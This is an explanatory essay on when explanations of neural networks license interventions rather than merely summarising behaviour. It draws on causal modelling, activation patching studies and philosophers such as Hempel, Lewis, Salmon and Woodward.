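# When explanations of neural networks support interventions and when they only summarise behaviour

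## Summaries, explanations and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers record what happens inside a trained network, change parts of it, and write accounts of what the parts do. Some of these accounts let a reader predict what would happen if someone changed a part. Others only describe patterns that researchers have already seen, and can't be used to predict the effects of changes. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use such an account to repair or steer a network, and philosophers of science were studying it long before language models existed.

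Two devices that add two-digit numbers illustrate the difference. The carry adder uses the method children learn at school. It adds the ones digits, sets a carry to 1 if they total ten or more and to 0 otherwise, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. The look-up adder does no arithmetic. It holds a table of 8,100 answers, one for each ordered pair of numbers from 10 to 99. Both display 91 when given 27 and 64, and they agree on every other pair, so comparing their answers will never tell them apart.

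Suppose someone forces the carry to 0 in the carry adder. The ones digits still add up to 11, so the answer still ends in 1, but the tens come to 8 and the display shows 81. By the same reasoning, 3,645 of the 8,100 answers fall by ten and the other 4,455 stay the same. The look-up adder has no carry to force. Someone could overwrite its entry for 27 and 64 with 81, but that would change only one of the 8,100 answers.

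An *intervention* sets part of a system to a chosen value from outside while the rest runs as usual. A *counterfactual* states what would have happened had something been different, such as "Had the carry been 0, the display would have shown 81". An account *licenses* an intervention when it justifies predicting the result in advance. A *behavioural summary* describes regularities between inputs, internal activity and outputs. It leaves open what would happen if a part changed, so it licenses no interventions. For example, "Whenever the ones digits add up to ten or more, the answer has one more ten than the tens digits supply" is a behavioural summary that is true of both adders.

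An explanation based on the inside of a device can still be only a summary of its behaviour. Imagine that the look-up adder has a lamp that lights whenever the ones digits add up to ten or more. The lamp receives a signal from the keypad but sends none to the rest of the device. An observer would find a perfect correlation between the lamp and the extra ten, and might well label the lamp "carry", but removing it would not change any answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes in this way between information that an observer can decode from a system and information that the system's later computations use.

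Summaries are still useful. Someone who only wants correct sums needs to know that the device adds correctly, but doesn't need to know how it handles carries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that behavioural tests of AI models are fast and need few resources, since a tester only has to run the model and compare its outputs with reference answers. They add that such tests help researchers decide which behaviours to examine more closely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) goes further and treats the usual contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches as misleading. That seems right, if limited, because a mechanism is always a mechanism for some behaviour, which somebody has to describe first.

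Using a summary as an explanation causes problems because, as Barez and colleagues note, two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one through robust features and the other through brittle shortcuts. The look-up adder is also less far-fetched than it sounds. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner treat memorisation as the null hypothesis for any impressive performance, and cite experiments in which networks memorised huge sets of randomly labelled examples, where there was no rule to find.

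### What there is to change in a network

A neural network does arithmetic in a series of *layers*. A language model first turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers. Each layer then uses weights set during training to combine the numbers from the previous layer. The number or list of numbers that a part of the network computes for a given input is that part's *activation*. In the standard version of BERT, a language model from 2018, every layer computes 768 numbers for each position in the sentence.

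Those 768 numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with 768 dimensions. A *direction* in this activation space is defined by a fixed weight for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results measures how far the point lies along that direction. Researchers look at directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things. A *feature* is a direction, or a subspace spanned by several directions, that someone proposes as the carrier of one property, such as whether a sentence has a plural subject. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that also affect behaviour, while Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply it to any subspace and leave the subspace's meaning to be settled by further evidence. On either usage, researchers have to show that the direction affects behaviour. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's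 components and connections that someone proposes as responsible for a behaviour.

Two kinds of intervention are common. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. An *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, runs the network on one input while replacing part of its state with the value it takes on another. The carry adder allows the same operation. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which also looks for a carry inside a real language model, pairs 27 + 64 with 18 + 11. The second sum has a carry of 0, so copying its carry into the first sum should change the answer from 91 to 81.

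The exact number matters because cutting the adder's power cable also changes its answers. The cable is therefore causally relevant, but it doesn't compute a carry. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role for this reason. They advise researchers to name the operation a component is supposed to perform, then derive which quantities an intervention should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same.

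### Causal models

Deriving such predictions requires a *causal model*, which is a set of variables with a function for each that computes its value from the values of others. If the two numbers have digits a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, the carry adder is the following model.

- carry: c = 1 if a₀ + b₀ ≥ 10, otherwise 0
- ones: u = the last digit of a₀ + b₀
- tens: t = a₁ + b₁ + c
- answer: 10t + u

For 27 + 64 this gives c = 1, u = 1, t = 9 and the answer 91. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant and leaves the other functions alone. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) uses the everyday example of rent control, where the equation for an apartment's rent becomes "rent = r" regardless of what determined the rent before. Forcing the carry to 0, written do(c = 0) in standard notation, lowers t to 8 and leaves u at 1, so the answer becomes 81. The look-up adder's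 model has a single function, from the pair of numbers to the table entry, so do(c = 0) has no meaning there.

To predict what happens when a carry is changed, an explanation must give the functions that read the carry. Suppose a third device computes its ones by subtraction, as u = a₀ + b₀ − 10c, and is otherwise identical to the carry adder. It gets every sum right. Forcing its carry to 0 on 27 + 64 makes u 11 and t 8, so the answer is still 80 + 11 = 91, because the ones column keeps the ten that the tens column loses. Knowing only that the device has a carry therefore doesn't justify a prediction of 81.

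Neural networks fit this framework naturally. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that the diagram of which parts of a network feed which others is already its causal graph. The activations are the variables, and the layers supply the functions. Zeroing a unit or patching in an activation is an intervention in the sense above. This causal graph describes the network's own workings and implies nothing about whether the network has learned any causal facts about the world.

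### Three levels of question

Seeing that the carry is 0 differs from setting it to 0. An observer who sees c = 0 during a normal run can infer that the ones digits added up to nine or less, but someone who forces c = 0 learns nothing about the digits, which are still whatever the user typed. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, builds a three-level hierarchy on this kind of difference. Questions of *association* are about what seeing one thing tells us about another, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Questions of *intervention* are about what happens if we act, for example by doubling the price. Past sales records do not settle this, because earlier price rises may have happened under other conditions. Questions of *counterfactuals* are about a particular case whose outcome we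 know, such as whether the aspirin stopped my headache. In symbols, the three are P(y | x), P(y | do(x)) and P(yₓ | x′, y′), where the last is the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

Grammatical number is a harmless example. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", the verb has to agree with "author", not the plural "teachers" in between.

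At the level of association, researchers train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to guess from the activations alone whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and decoding the word from the ripples, which would hardly show that the pond represents the word.

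In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) used probes to find eight directions in BERT's activation space that separate singular from plural subjects, and then pushed activations towards the opposite number. If λⱼ is an activation's coordinate along direction bⱼ, the edit replaces the activation h with h − α Σ λⱼbⱼ. Setting α = 1 reduces the coordinates to zero, α = 2 reverses their signs, and larger values push them further in the opposite direction. If the edit only destroyed the number information, BERT should choose between "is" and "are" at chance, but if it reversed the number, BERT should choose wrongly nearly every time. With α = 5, applied at layer 8 to every position in the sentence, BERT went from 91.7% correct to 84.6% incorrect. The edit did not harm predictions for words that carry no number, whereas the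 same edit along eight random dimensions made those predictions far worse, which is good evidence that the directions found by the probes encode number in particular.

The result has held up in newer models. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) controlled verb agreement in four language models by changing a single direction at a time, replacing its value with the one from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number. Directions they trained on one language also worked on others, and worked better when the two languages had more similar syntax.

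A counterfactual question concerns one sentence. For example, BERT predicted "is" after "The author that the teachers admire". Would it have predicted "are" if the number coordinates had been reversed? The average effect does not settle this, since about 15% of the verbs were still correct after the edit. Joshi and colleagues judge that roughly half the claims in a sample of interpretability papers can be read as stronger than their evidence. They insist on distinguishing an average effect over many prompts from the effect on each prompt.

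### What a rerun can settle

In medicine the third level is where experiments give out. As Pearl observes, nobody can take the patients who received a drug and run the trial again on the same people without it. A network has no such problem. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) spells out why: there is no randomness inside the network, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine every activation and the output. (Chatbots often pick their words partly at random, but the draw comes after the network has computed its probabilities, and an engineer can fix it.)

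*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes the usual three steps for working out a counterfactual. Abduction infers the background conditions behind what actually happened, action changes the chosen variable, and prediction runs the model forward from there. Abduction is the hard step with patients because their background conditions are mostly unknown. A network's background condition is its input, which the researcher already has. The researcher can therefore compute any counterfactual stated in terms of activations by editing an activation and running the remaining layers.

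This seems to clash with Joshi and colleagues, who hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision and require a model specifying what is held fixed. But the two views are mostly compatible, because people phrase the claims they care about in terms of concepts rather than activations. For example, "Had the subject been plural, BERT would have written 'are'" refers to a concept, so someone has to decide which change to the activations counts as making the subject plural.

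Hao and Linzen's results depend heavily on that decision. Editing every position at layer 8 made 84.6% of the verbs wrong, while editing only the subject's position made 42.5% wrong. Much of the gap comes from sentences like "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where "admires" is a second sign of a singular subject. In such sentences the edit at the subject's position had no effect, while in sentences without a second cue the same edit, at the early layers, brought accuracy close to zero. The effect also depends on the layer. At the last few layers, directions found at the subject's position did nothing, but directions found at the verb's position brought accuracy down to 7.6%. Each figure correctly measures the effect of a different edit to the activations, and the phrase "had the subject been plural" does not specify which edit is meant.

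This also helps show why a full list of a network's weights is a poor explanation. Millière and Buckner remark that a complete mathematical description of a language model, as one giant function, would on its own be useless for explaining the model's behaviour in a specific context. Yet that description can be used to work out the effect of any change to the activations, which no existing explanation allows. But it doesn't translate words like "plural" and "carry" into activations, and anyone who supplies such a translation can get it wrong.

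Philosophy of science offers three criteria for judging whether an account supports interventions. *Law-likeness* requires that the regularity it describes would also hold in cases that never occurred, and is not an accident of the cases collected. *Robustness under intervention* requires that the regularity still hold when someone sets parts of the system to new values, across some range of changes that the account should specify. *A tie to real structure* requires that the account's terms correspond to parts and dependencies inside the system. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver, whose work is discussed in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), formulated this requirement as a mapping from model to mechanism.

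## Law-likeness: telling laws from accidental regularities

Hempel and Oppenheim made the best-known early attempt to distinguish explanations from descriptions. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), they proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the particular circumstances. Philosophers call this the *deductive-nomological model*, from *nomos*, the Greek word for law. Hempel and Oppenheim valued explanations for letting people anticipate new events and, to some extent, control them, so their model should also help to decide which interventions an account supports.

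### Explanation as deduction

When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises quickly. Hempel and Oppenheim explain this from premises like these:

- Circumstance: the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury.
- Circumstance: someone has just put it into hot water.
- Law: glass and mercury expand when heated, and mercury expands considerably more.
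- Law: glass conducts heat poorly.

The heat reaches the glass first. The tube expands, leaving more room inside, so the mercury drops. Once the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands more than the glass did, and the column rises.

The model sets four conditions. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include at least one general law that the deduction needs (without the law that mercury expands more than glass, we could deduce the drop but not the rise). The premises must be testable by observation or experiment. They must also be true, not just strongly supported by evidence. If strong evidence were enough, an explanation could be correct until new evidence came in, whereas we would normally say that it had been wrong all along.

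On this view, explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in whether we already know the outcome. Hempel and Oppenheim regard "the car turned over because a tyre blew out" as incomplete because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

### Laws and accidents

Hempel's model of explanation depends on being able to recognise a law. Two of his examples, compared in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, show why this is hard. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law. "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may also be true, but only by coincidence. The law about gases supports the counterfactual that the helium in this balloon would have expanded had we heated it, whereas the fact about the board doesn't support the claim that a neighbour with a full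 head of hair would have been bald had the town elected her.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a statement *lawlike* if it has everything a law needs except, possibly, truth. Hempel and Oppenheim tried to distinguish lawlike statements from accidental regularities by their wording. If a basket happens to hold only red apples, "every apple in this basket is red" is not a law, perhaps because it covers a limited number of things and mentions a particular basket. "All sixteen ice cubes in this tray are below 10°C" shares both features, but it is not a coincidence, because it follows from more general laws. Hempel and Oppenheim call such statements *derivative* laws and apply the restrictions on wording only to the fundamental laws they follow from.

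Clever definitions get around these restrictions. If "ferple" means "either an apple in the basket or a sample of ferric oxide", then "everything ferple is red" has unlimited scope and doesn't mention the basket. Goodman's own example is "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman argued that we can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

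The problem remains even with ordinary words. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, supposes that no gold sphere has a mass above 100,000 kg and that no sphere of enriched uranium does either. Only the statement about uranium is a law. Nobody could build the uranium sphere because the critical mass of enriched uranium is a few kilograms, whereas two large gold hemispheres could be put together to make a large gold sphere. Salmon finds that laws support counterfactuals and limit what is physically possible, but that we seem to need to know which statements are laws before we can tell which ones do these things.

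David Lewis proposed an influential solution, the *best-system account*. It starts from all the ways of organising the truths about the world into axioms and their consequences. Some of these systems are strong, in that a lot follows from them, and some are simple. Making every truth an axiom, for instance, gives strength at the expense of simplicity. The laws are the generalisations that belong to every system with the best balance of the two. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* explains, the limit on uranium spheres plausibly follows from quantum theory and facts about uranium, which a good system would contain anyway. The limit on gold spheres would need its own axiom and would add almost no strength.

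Critics object that simplicity depends on human interests and on the language in which we write the axioms. They also object that the account counts some accidental facts as laws. For example, adding the fact that the planets orbit in roughly the same plane would make the system much stronger and only slightly more complex, but that fact is a result of how the solar system formed. David Armstrong instead held that a law is a relation of necessitation between properties, so that being uranium necessitates being smaller than a certain size. Lewis replied that calling the relation "necessitation" does not show that it necessitates anything. Other philosophers, including Bas van Fraassen, deny that there are laws.

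On Lewis's account, laws are themselves summaries, which complicates the contrast between summaries and explanations. But Lewis's laws summarise everything that ever happens, while a behavioural summary of a network covers only the prompts somebody happened to try.

Salmon's circle is also less of an obstacle for people who study networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, Hempel agreed that support for counterfactuals is a symptom of a law, but thought counterfactuals too problematic to serve as an independent test. Researchers can settle individual counterfactuals about a network by rerunning it, then use the results as evidence about which generalisations are law-like. They still need the generalisations for inputs and edits that nobody has run, which are nearly all of the possible ones.

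### Three deductions that mislead

Even if we had a perfect list of laws, deducing an outcome from them wouldn't always tell us how to change it.

A flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ, where θ is the angle of the sun above the horizon. When the sun is at 45°, a 10-metre pole has a 10-metre shadow. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height or the pole's height from the shadow's length, and both deductions meet all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions. But sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow by two metres, while shining a lamp on the last two metres of shadow does not change the pole. The equation does not show which length depends on the other. The carry adder has the same asymmetry. An observer can deduce that the carry was 1 from the digits of 27 and 64 and the answer 91, but painting 81 on the display would not change the carry to 0.

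A falling barometer is a reliable sign of a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, so the regularity is not a coincidence like the school-board one. On a day when the reading stayed high, we can reasonably say that if it had been low, a storm would probably have been on the way. But pushing the needle down by hand does not bring on a storm. The generalisation supports counterfactuals about what normally accompanies a low reading, which differ from counterfactuals about what would happen if someone moved the needle.

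The look-up adder's lamp is a barometer in this sense. Its link with the extra ten is law-like, since it holds even for pairs of numbers that nobody has typed, but the lamp doesn't affect the answers. Likewise, testing a probe on thousands of fresh sentences can show that the correlation is not an accident of the original sample, but no number of sentences can rule out that the probe is reading something that has no effect on the model's output.

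Salmon's example of John Jones involves a different failure. All males who regularly take birth-control pills fail to get pregnant, and Jones is a male who regularly takes them, so he fails to get pregnant. The deduction is valid and its generalisation is arguably a law, but Jones could stop taking the pills without changing the outcome. Salmon proposed that an explanation should cite only factors that change the probability of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the probability of pregnancy as 0 both for males who take the pills and for males in general, so the pills are irrelevant among males.

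A component of a network can be as irrelevant as Jones's pills. Suppose a component is active every time a model answers a certain kind of question correctly. "Whenever the question is of this kind and the component is active, the answer is correct" may have no exceptions even if the component contributes nothing to the answer. Salmon's comparison needs cases in which the component is inactive. If it is active on every input, a researcher can create those cases by ablating it.

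### Nomologicity as a virtue

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, brought laws into the debate about interpretability. They wanted principled reasons to prefer one explanation of a network to another, and drew on several traditions in the philosophy of science to build the Explanatory Virtues Framework.

In this framework, an explanation is valid if it is about the network itself (not, for example, how a chatbot samples its words), refers to real entities inside the network, makes testable predictions, and is "causal-mechanistic", meaning that it traces a continuous chain of causes. The framework then ranks valid explanations by their virtues. *Accuracy* is the probability of the observed data given the explanation, P(x_T | E), and *fruitfulness* is the same probability for data not available when the explanation was devised. An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small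 edit to it would increase its log accuracy minus its complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider fruitfulness, being hard to vary, and simplicity the most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

Another virtue is *nomologicity*, which an explanation has if it "appeals to general laws or universal principles about neural networks". Unlike accuracy or fruitfulness, nomologicity has no formula.

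Ayonrinde and Jaburi graded four approaches to interpretability against the framework. Three got the lowest grade for nomologicity: clustering, which sorts inputs or activations into groups; sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time; and circuits. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of a network's minimum accuracy, got the middle grade. The complaint about circuits is that researchers mostly study them one at a time, and often have no general principles about which circuits to expect in a network or how circuits in different contexts are related. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved.

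These grades are the judgements of two people using their own rubric, but the description of circuit research seems fair. They also claim that sciences which look for laws have tended to progress faster. This is harder to accept, because molecular biology progressed very quickly by finding mechanisms.

The framework also seems inconsistent, because its definition of "causal-mechanistic" requires a chain of causes "rather than statistical correlations or general laws", yet it then counts an appeal to general laws as a virtue. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the definition with a metal rod that expands when heated. The statement that all metals expand when heated gives a law without a mechanism. The mechanism is that heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them.

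They reply in a footnote that laws and mechanisms are not exclusive alternatives, because laws can help to explain and unify low-level phenomena. Their companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), also gives a milder definition, on which an explanation should identify causal processes "rather than just describing" correlations or laws. The word "just" removes most of the conflict, because it allows a law to add to a causal chain but not to replace it. The chain itself also depends on general claims, since the explanation of this rod applies to other rods only if heat makes metal atoms in general vibrate more.

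But nomologicity is a poor guide to which interventions an explanation supports. The bare law about metals is enough to predict what heating will do. A one-metre steel rod grows by about 1.2 millimetres when its temperature rises by 100°C, and an engineer can use that figure without knowing anything about atoms. The law doesn't help predict what would happen if someone altered the forces between the atoms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat a complete trace of a network's computation as a valid explanation with no nomologicity, yet the functions that generate the trace can be used to predict the effect of any intervention on the activations.

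To support an intervention, a generalisation must cover the variable that someone is going to change, and the outcome must depend causally on that variable. The carry adder's rule that the tens digits and the carry add up to t meets both requirements, although it holds for only one device. A rule about one component of one network can meet them too. Hempel and Oppenheim might have counted such rules as derivative laws at best, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition excludes them because it requires universal principles about neural networks. The philosopher James Woodward avoids this difficulty by not requiring laws and instead asking over what range of changes a generalisation continues to hold.

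### Candidate laws about networks

If there are universal principles about neural networks, one place to look for them is in what separately trained networks share. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tested whether language models share an algorithm for completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one throughout the Pythia family.

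Sun and Toneva's method compares two models without anyone having to describe the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether two variants of the same model have more similar activations than variants of different models. The score is near 0 if variants of the same model are always more similar. It is near 1 if they are more similar only half the time, in which case the activations are no evidence that the models work differently. To calibrate the score, they built 600 small networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list and others count duplicates, and pairs with one of each averaged 0.01. On the sentences about John and Mary, pairs within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, while pairs of a GPT-2 and a Pythia model averaged 0.13.

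This is strong evidence against the simple law that all language models do this task in the same way. The narrower generalisation that Pythia models share a circuit might be a law, or it might be like the bald school board. The Pythia models share a general design and were trained on the same text. If that is why they share a circuit, the generalisation is like the one about the ice cubes, and another model built and trained in the same way would have had the circuit too. The comparison does not show which of the shared conditions matters.

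Replacing the name "Pythia" with a full description of the design and the text would make the statement sound more general, but it wouldn't settle whether the statement is a law. Michael Tooley makes this point in *The Nature of Laws* with the example of a garden in which all the fruit are apples. One can describe the garden in general terms so detailed that they fit no other garden, but it is still doubtful that the resulting statement about "any garden" of that description is a law.

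Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the result to a large one. This could save a lot of work, but it wouldn't by itself justify intervening on the large model. They note that circuits in larger models have more components even when the algorithm is the same, so researchers can't tell from an account of the small model which components to ablate in the large one.

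A recurring regularity is at best a statistical law, and Hempel's example of penicillin shows why such a law can fail in individual cases. Penicillin cures most streptococcal infections but does nothing against a resistant strain. A doctor who knows the overall cure rate can predict that a patient will probably recover, but needs to identify the strain to know what the drug would do. Similarly, someone who had studied only Pythia models would probably have been right about the next Pythia model but wrong about GPT-2.

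*Induction heads* are perhaps the most familiar candidates. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and promotes the word that followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in the text, for example, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite evidence that models reuse these heads for many tasks, but they say the wider search for universal representations and algorithms has had mixed results.

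Two generalisations about induction heads are easily confused. "Language models develop induction heads" describes a population of models. It gives a researcher a reason to look for such a head in a new model, but doesn't imply that any particular answer depends on one. "This head promotes whatever followed the current word last time" describes part of one network and has clear counterfactual consequences. When the current word is "Mrs", for example, the head should have promoted "Ramsay" if the earlier text had been "Mrs Ramsay". A researcher can test this by swapping in the head's activation from a text with that name. The prediction doesn't depend on whether any other network has an induction head.

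*Scaling laws* relate a model's size, training data and computing power to its loss, which is its average error in predicting text. In a simple form, with enough data and computing power, the loss is proportional to N^(−b), where N is the number of parameters. If b is 0.07, a model with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 15% lower. Engineers choose each model's size before training it, so the evidence comes from interventions, and scaling laws support counterfactuals about individual training runs. For example, if engineers had trained a particular model at ten times the size, its loss would have been about 15% lower. But scaling laws have no variables for anything inside the trained network. Deleting nine-tenths of its parameters would not produce the model that engineers would have got by training one a tenth of the size, and the damage would depend on which parameters they deleted.

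A more ambitious approach is to derive laws from the way networks learn. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider a network that sees red and blue squares and circles. One can draw an arrow in activation space from the average red circle to the average red square, and another from the average blue circle to the average blue square. If the network represents shape in the same way for both colours, the arrows are parallel and the cosine of the angle between them is 1. For a simple linear network, Yang and colleagues prove that training takes this cosine to

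α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)),

where νₓ and ν_y measure how much the inputs and the training targets vary with particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to how much they vary with shape alone. If both are 0.25, α ends up at 0.6. If the targets had not depended on such combinations at all, ν_y would have been 0 and the arrows would have become parallel.

This is a law in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, proved from more general principles, and it supports counterfactuals about how training would have turned out. The exact formula holds only under strong assumptions, including a final layer that is always at its optimum. But Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks with either of two common nonlinear functions, applying the function makes the arrows less parallel. An engineer can change this part of a finished network. When they removed nonlinearities in the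 image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, the arrows did become more parallel, and probes trained in one context worked better in another. The law therefore supports an intervention on a single network, but it predicts only how well a probe can read a concept, not how the network will answer.

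## Robustness under intervention

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, judges an explanation by the questions it can answer. A long straight wire with positive charge spread evenly along it produces an electric field of strength E = λ / (2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per metre, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Physicists derive this formula from Coulomb's law, so the derivation meets Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions. But they can also use it to work out how the field would have differed in other circumstances. It would have been half as strong at twice the distance, three times as strong with three times the charge, and unchanged if the wire had been iron instead of copper. Woodward calls these *what-if-things-had-been-different questions*, and holds that an account explains an outcome if and only if it answers a range of them.

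Some true counterfactuals don't help anyone to change anything. Suppose a museum hangs all its paintings by Alfred Sisley in room 18. If a visitor asks whether a painting in room 17 is by Sisley, a guard can truthfully reply that if it were, it would be in room 18. But if someone carried a new Sisley into room 17, it would stay there. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls statements like the guard's *passive* counterfactuals, because they are about what to infer from a fact. *Active* counterfactuals are about what would happen if an intervention made something true, and only these count towards an explanation. By this test, a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse, and a man's birth-control pills don't explain why he doesn't get pregnant.

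A generalisation is *invariant* under a change if it would still hold after that change. The set of such changes is its *range of invariance*. Woodward argues that a generalisation can explain something only if it is invariant under at least some interventions on the variables it mentions. It doesn't have to be a law, and it may have exceptions.

### What counts as an intervention

To test whether a barometer's needle affects the weather, an experimenter has to set the needle independently of the air pressure. An experimenter who checked the pressure and set the needle to match would still find that storms followed low readings. Woodward suggests taking the readings from a random number generator and driving a nail through the dial to hold the needle at each one. Storms would then be equally common after high and low readings.

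Woodward turned this idea into a list of conditions, and revised the list in the book *Making Things Happen* (2003). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the later version. An intervention changes one variable, X, to find out whether it affects another, Y. In a drug trial, X is whether a patient takes the drug and Y is whether the patient recovers. Each condition below comes with an example of a trial that violates it.

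1. The intervention alone determines X. A trial in which doctors only recommend the drug violates this, because patients may decide whether to take it according to how ill they feel.
2. The intervention affects Y only through X. If patients know that they are getting the drug, and hope helps them to recover, the researchers will credit the drug with the effect of hope.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention affects Y by another route. If doctors give the drug to the healthier patients, good health leads both to treatment and to recovery.
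4. The other causes of Y stay as they were. In the 2000 paper, this condition forbids any correlation between the intervention and other causes of Y. A coin toss that happens to put most of the younger patients in the treatment group violates that version, even though nobody intended it.

The drug may still affect recovery through intermediate steps. If it works by killing bacteria, their death is part of its effect. The conditions also don't require a person to act, so a natural event can be an intervention if it has the right causes and effects.

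The 2000 paper adds that the generalisation must imply that the change in X would change Y. Suppose someone notices that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket are dimes and wonders whether being in the pocket makes them dimes. They could test this by adding a penny, which would stay a penny, but not by adding another dime, which is a dime already.

### Interventions on activations

Anyone who edits a network needs these conditions to hold. Suppose a researcher thinks that one direction in a language model's activations represents the carry in addition. The researcher tests this by copying the value along that direction from the model's run on 18 + 11, which has no carry, into its run on 27 + 64, which has one. If the researcher is right, the model's answer should change from 91 to 81.

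To meet the first condition, the researcher has to replace the old value instead of adding to it. Say the coordinate along this direction is 3 when there is a carry and −3 when there isn't. Subtracting 6 gives −3 for 27 + 64, as intended, but −9 for 18 + 11, which the model may never produce in a normal run. Setting the coordinate to −3 gives −3 for both sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes edits like the subtraction as *soft* interventions, because they leave the variable's usual causes in place. An example is an experiment that gives people random amounts of money on top of their ordinary income.

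Soft interventions are legitimate, but they test different causal claims. In Hao and Linzen's edit to BERT, too, the new value still depends on the sentence, because setting α = 5 changes a coordinate λ to −4λ. Their results justify predictions about applying the same rule to similar sentences, but they are weaker evidence about what any particular value of the coordinate does. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright warns that different kinds of intervention lead to different tests, and that different causal claims justify different actions.

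The second condition requires the edit to change the carry and nothing else that affects the answer. If the researcher copied the model's entire activation from 18 + 11, and that activation also held the ones digit, the model would receive a carry of 0 and a ones digit of 9. It would then output 89 instead of 81. Someone who checked only whether the answer had changed would wrongly count this as a success.

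The third and fourth conditions are easier to meet in networks, because a researcher can run the same input with and without the edit instead of comparing groups that may differ in other ways. The researcher can also check that, apart from the edited activation, only activations that depend on it change. But the choice of inputs still matters. If the researcher makes the edit only on sums where the model was already close to giving a different answer, the average effect will probably be larger than it would be for sums in general.

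Finally, the two inputs must have different carries. The sums 38 + 55 and 27 + 64 both have a carry of 1, so copying the carry from the first into the second should leave the answer at 91. This can't show that the direction represents the carry. It is still a useful check, because if the answer changes, the edit must be altering something else.

### How far a generalisation holds

Hooke's law, F = −kx, gives the force F with which a spring of stiffness k pulls back when someone stretches it by a distance x. The minus sign means that the force acts against the stretch. A spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre pulls back with 10 newtons when stretched by 5 cm, and with 20 newtons when stretched by 10 cm. The law supports interventions on x because anyone can choose x and work out the force in advance.

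Suppose that this spring has an elastic limit of 15 cm. For a stretch of 25 cm the law gives 50 newtons, but the metal yields and the real force is lower. If the spring stays 4 cm longer afterwards, pulling it to 5 cm beyond its original length will produce only about 2 newtons instead of 10. An intervention outside the range of invariance has therefore also made the law's predictions wrong for stretches that used to be inside it.

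Changes to things that the law doesn't mention can also break it. Woodward's examples are heating the spring and cutting it with shears. Half a spring is twice as stiff as the whole, so stretching it by 5 cm would produce 20 newtons. Stretching the spring in a way that deforms the metal can also make the law fail, even for a small x. Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of classical electromagnetism, also fail under extreme conditions, but within their range they hold no matter how someone moves the charges. Woodward sees this as a difference of degree. Both generalisations explain what happens within their ranges, but the range of Maxwell's equations is much larger.

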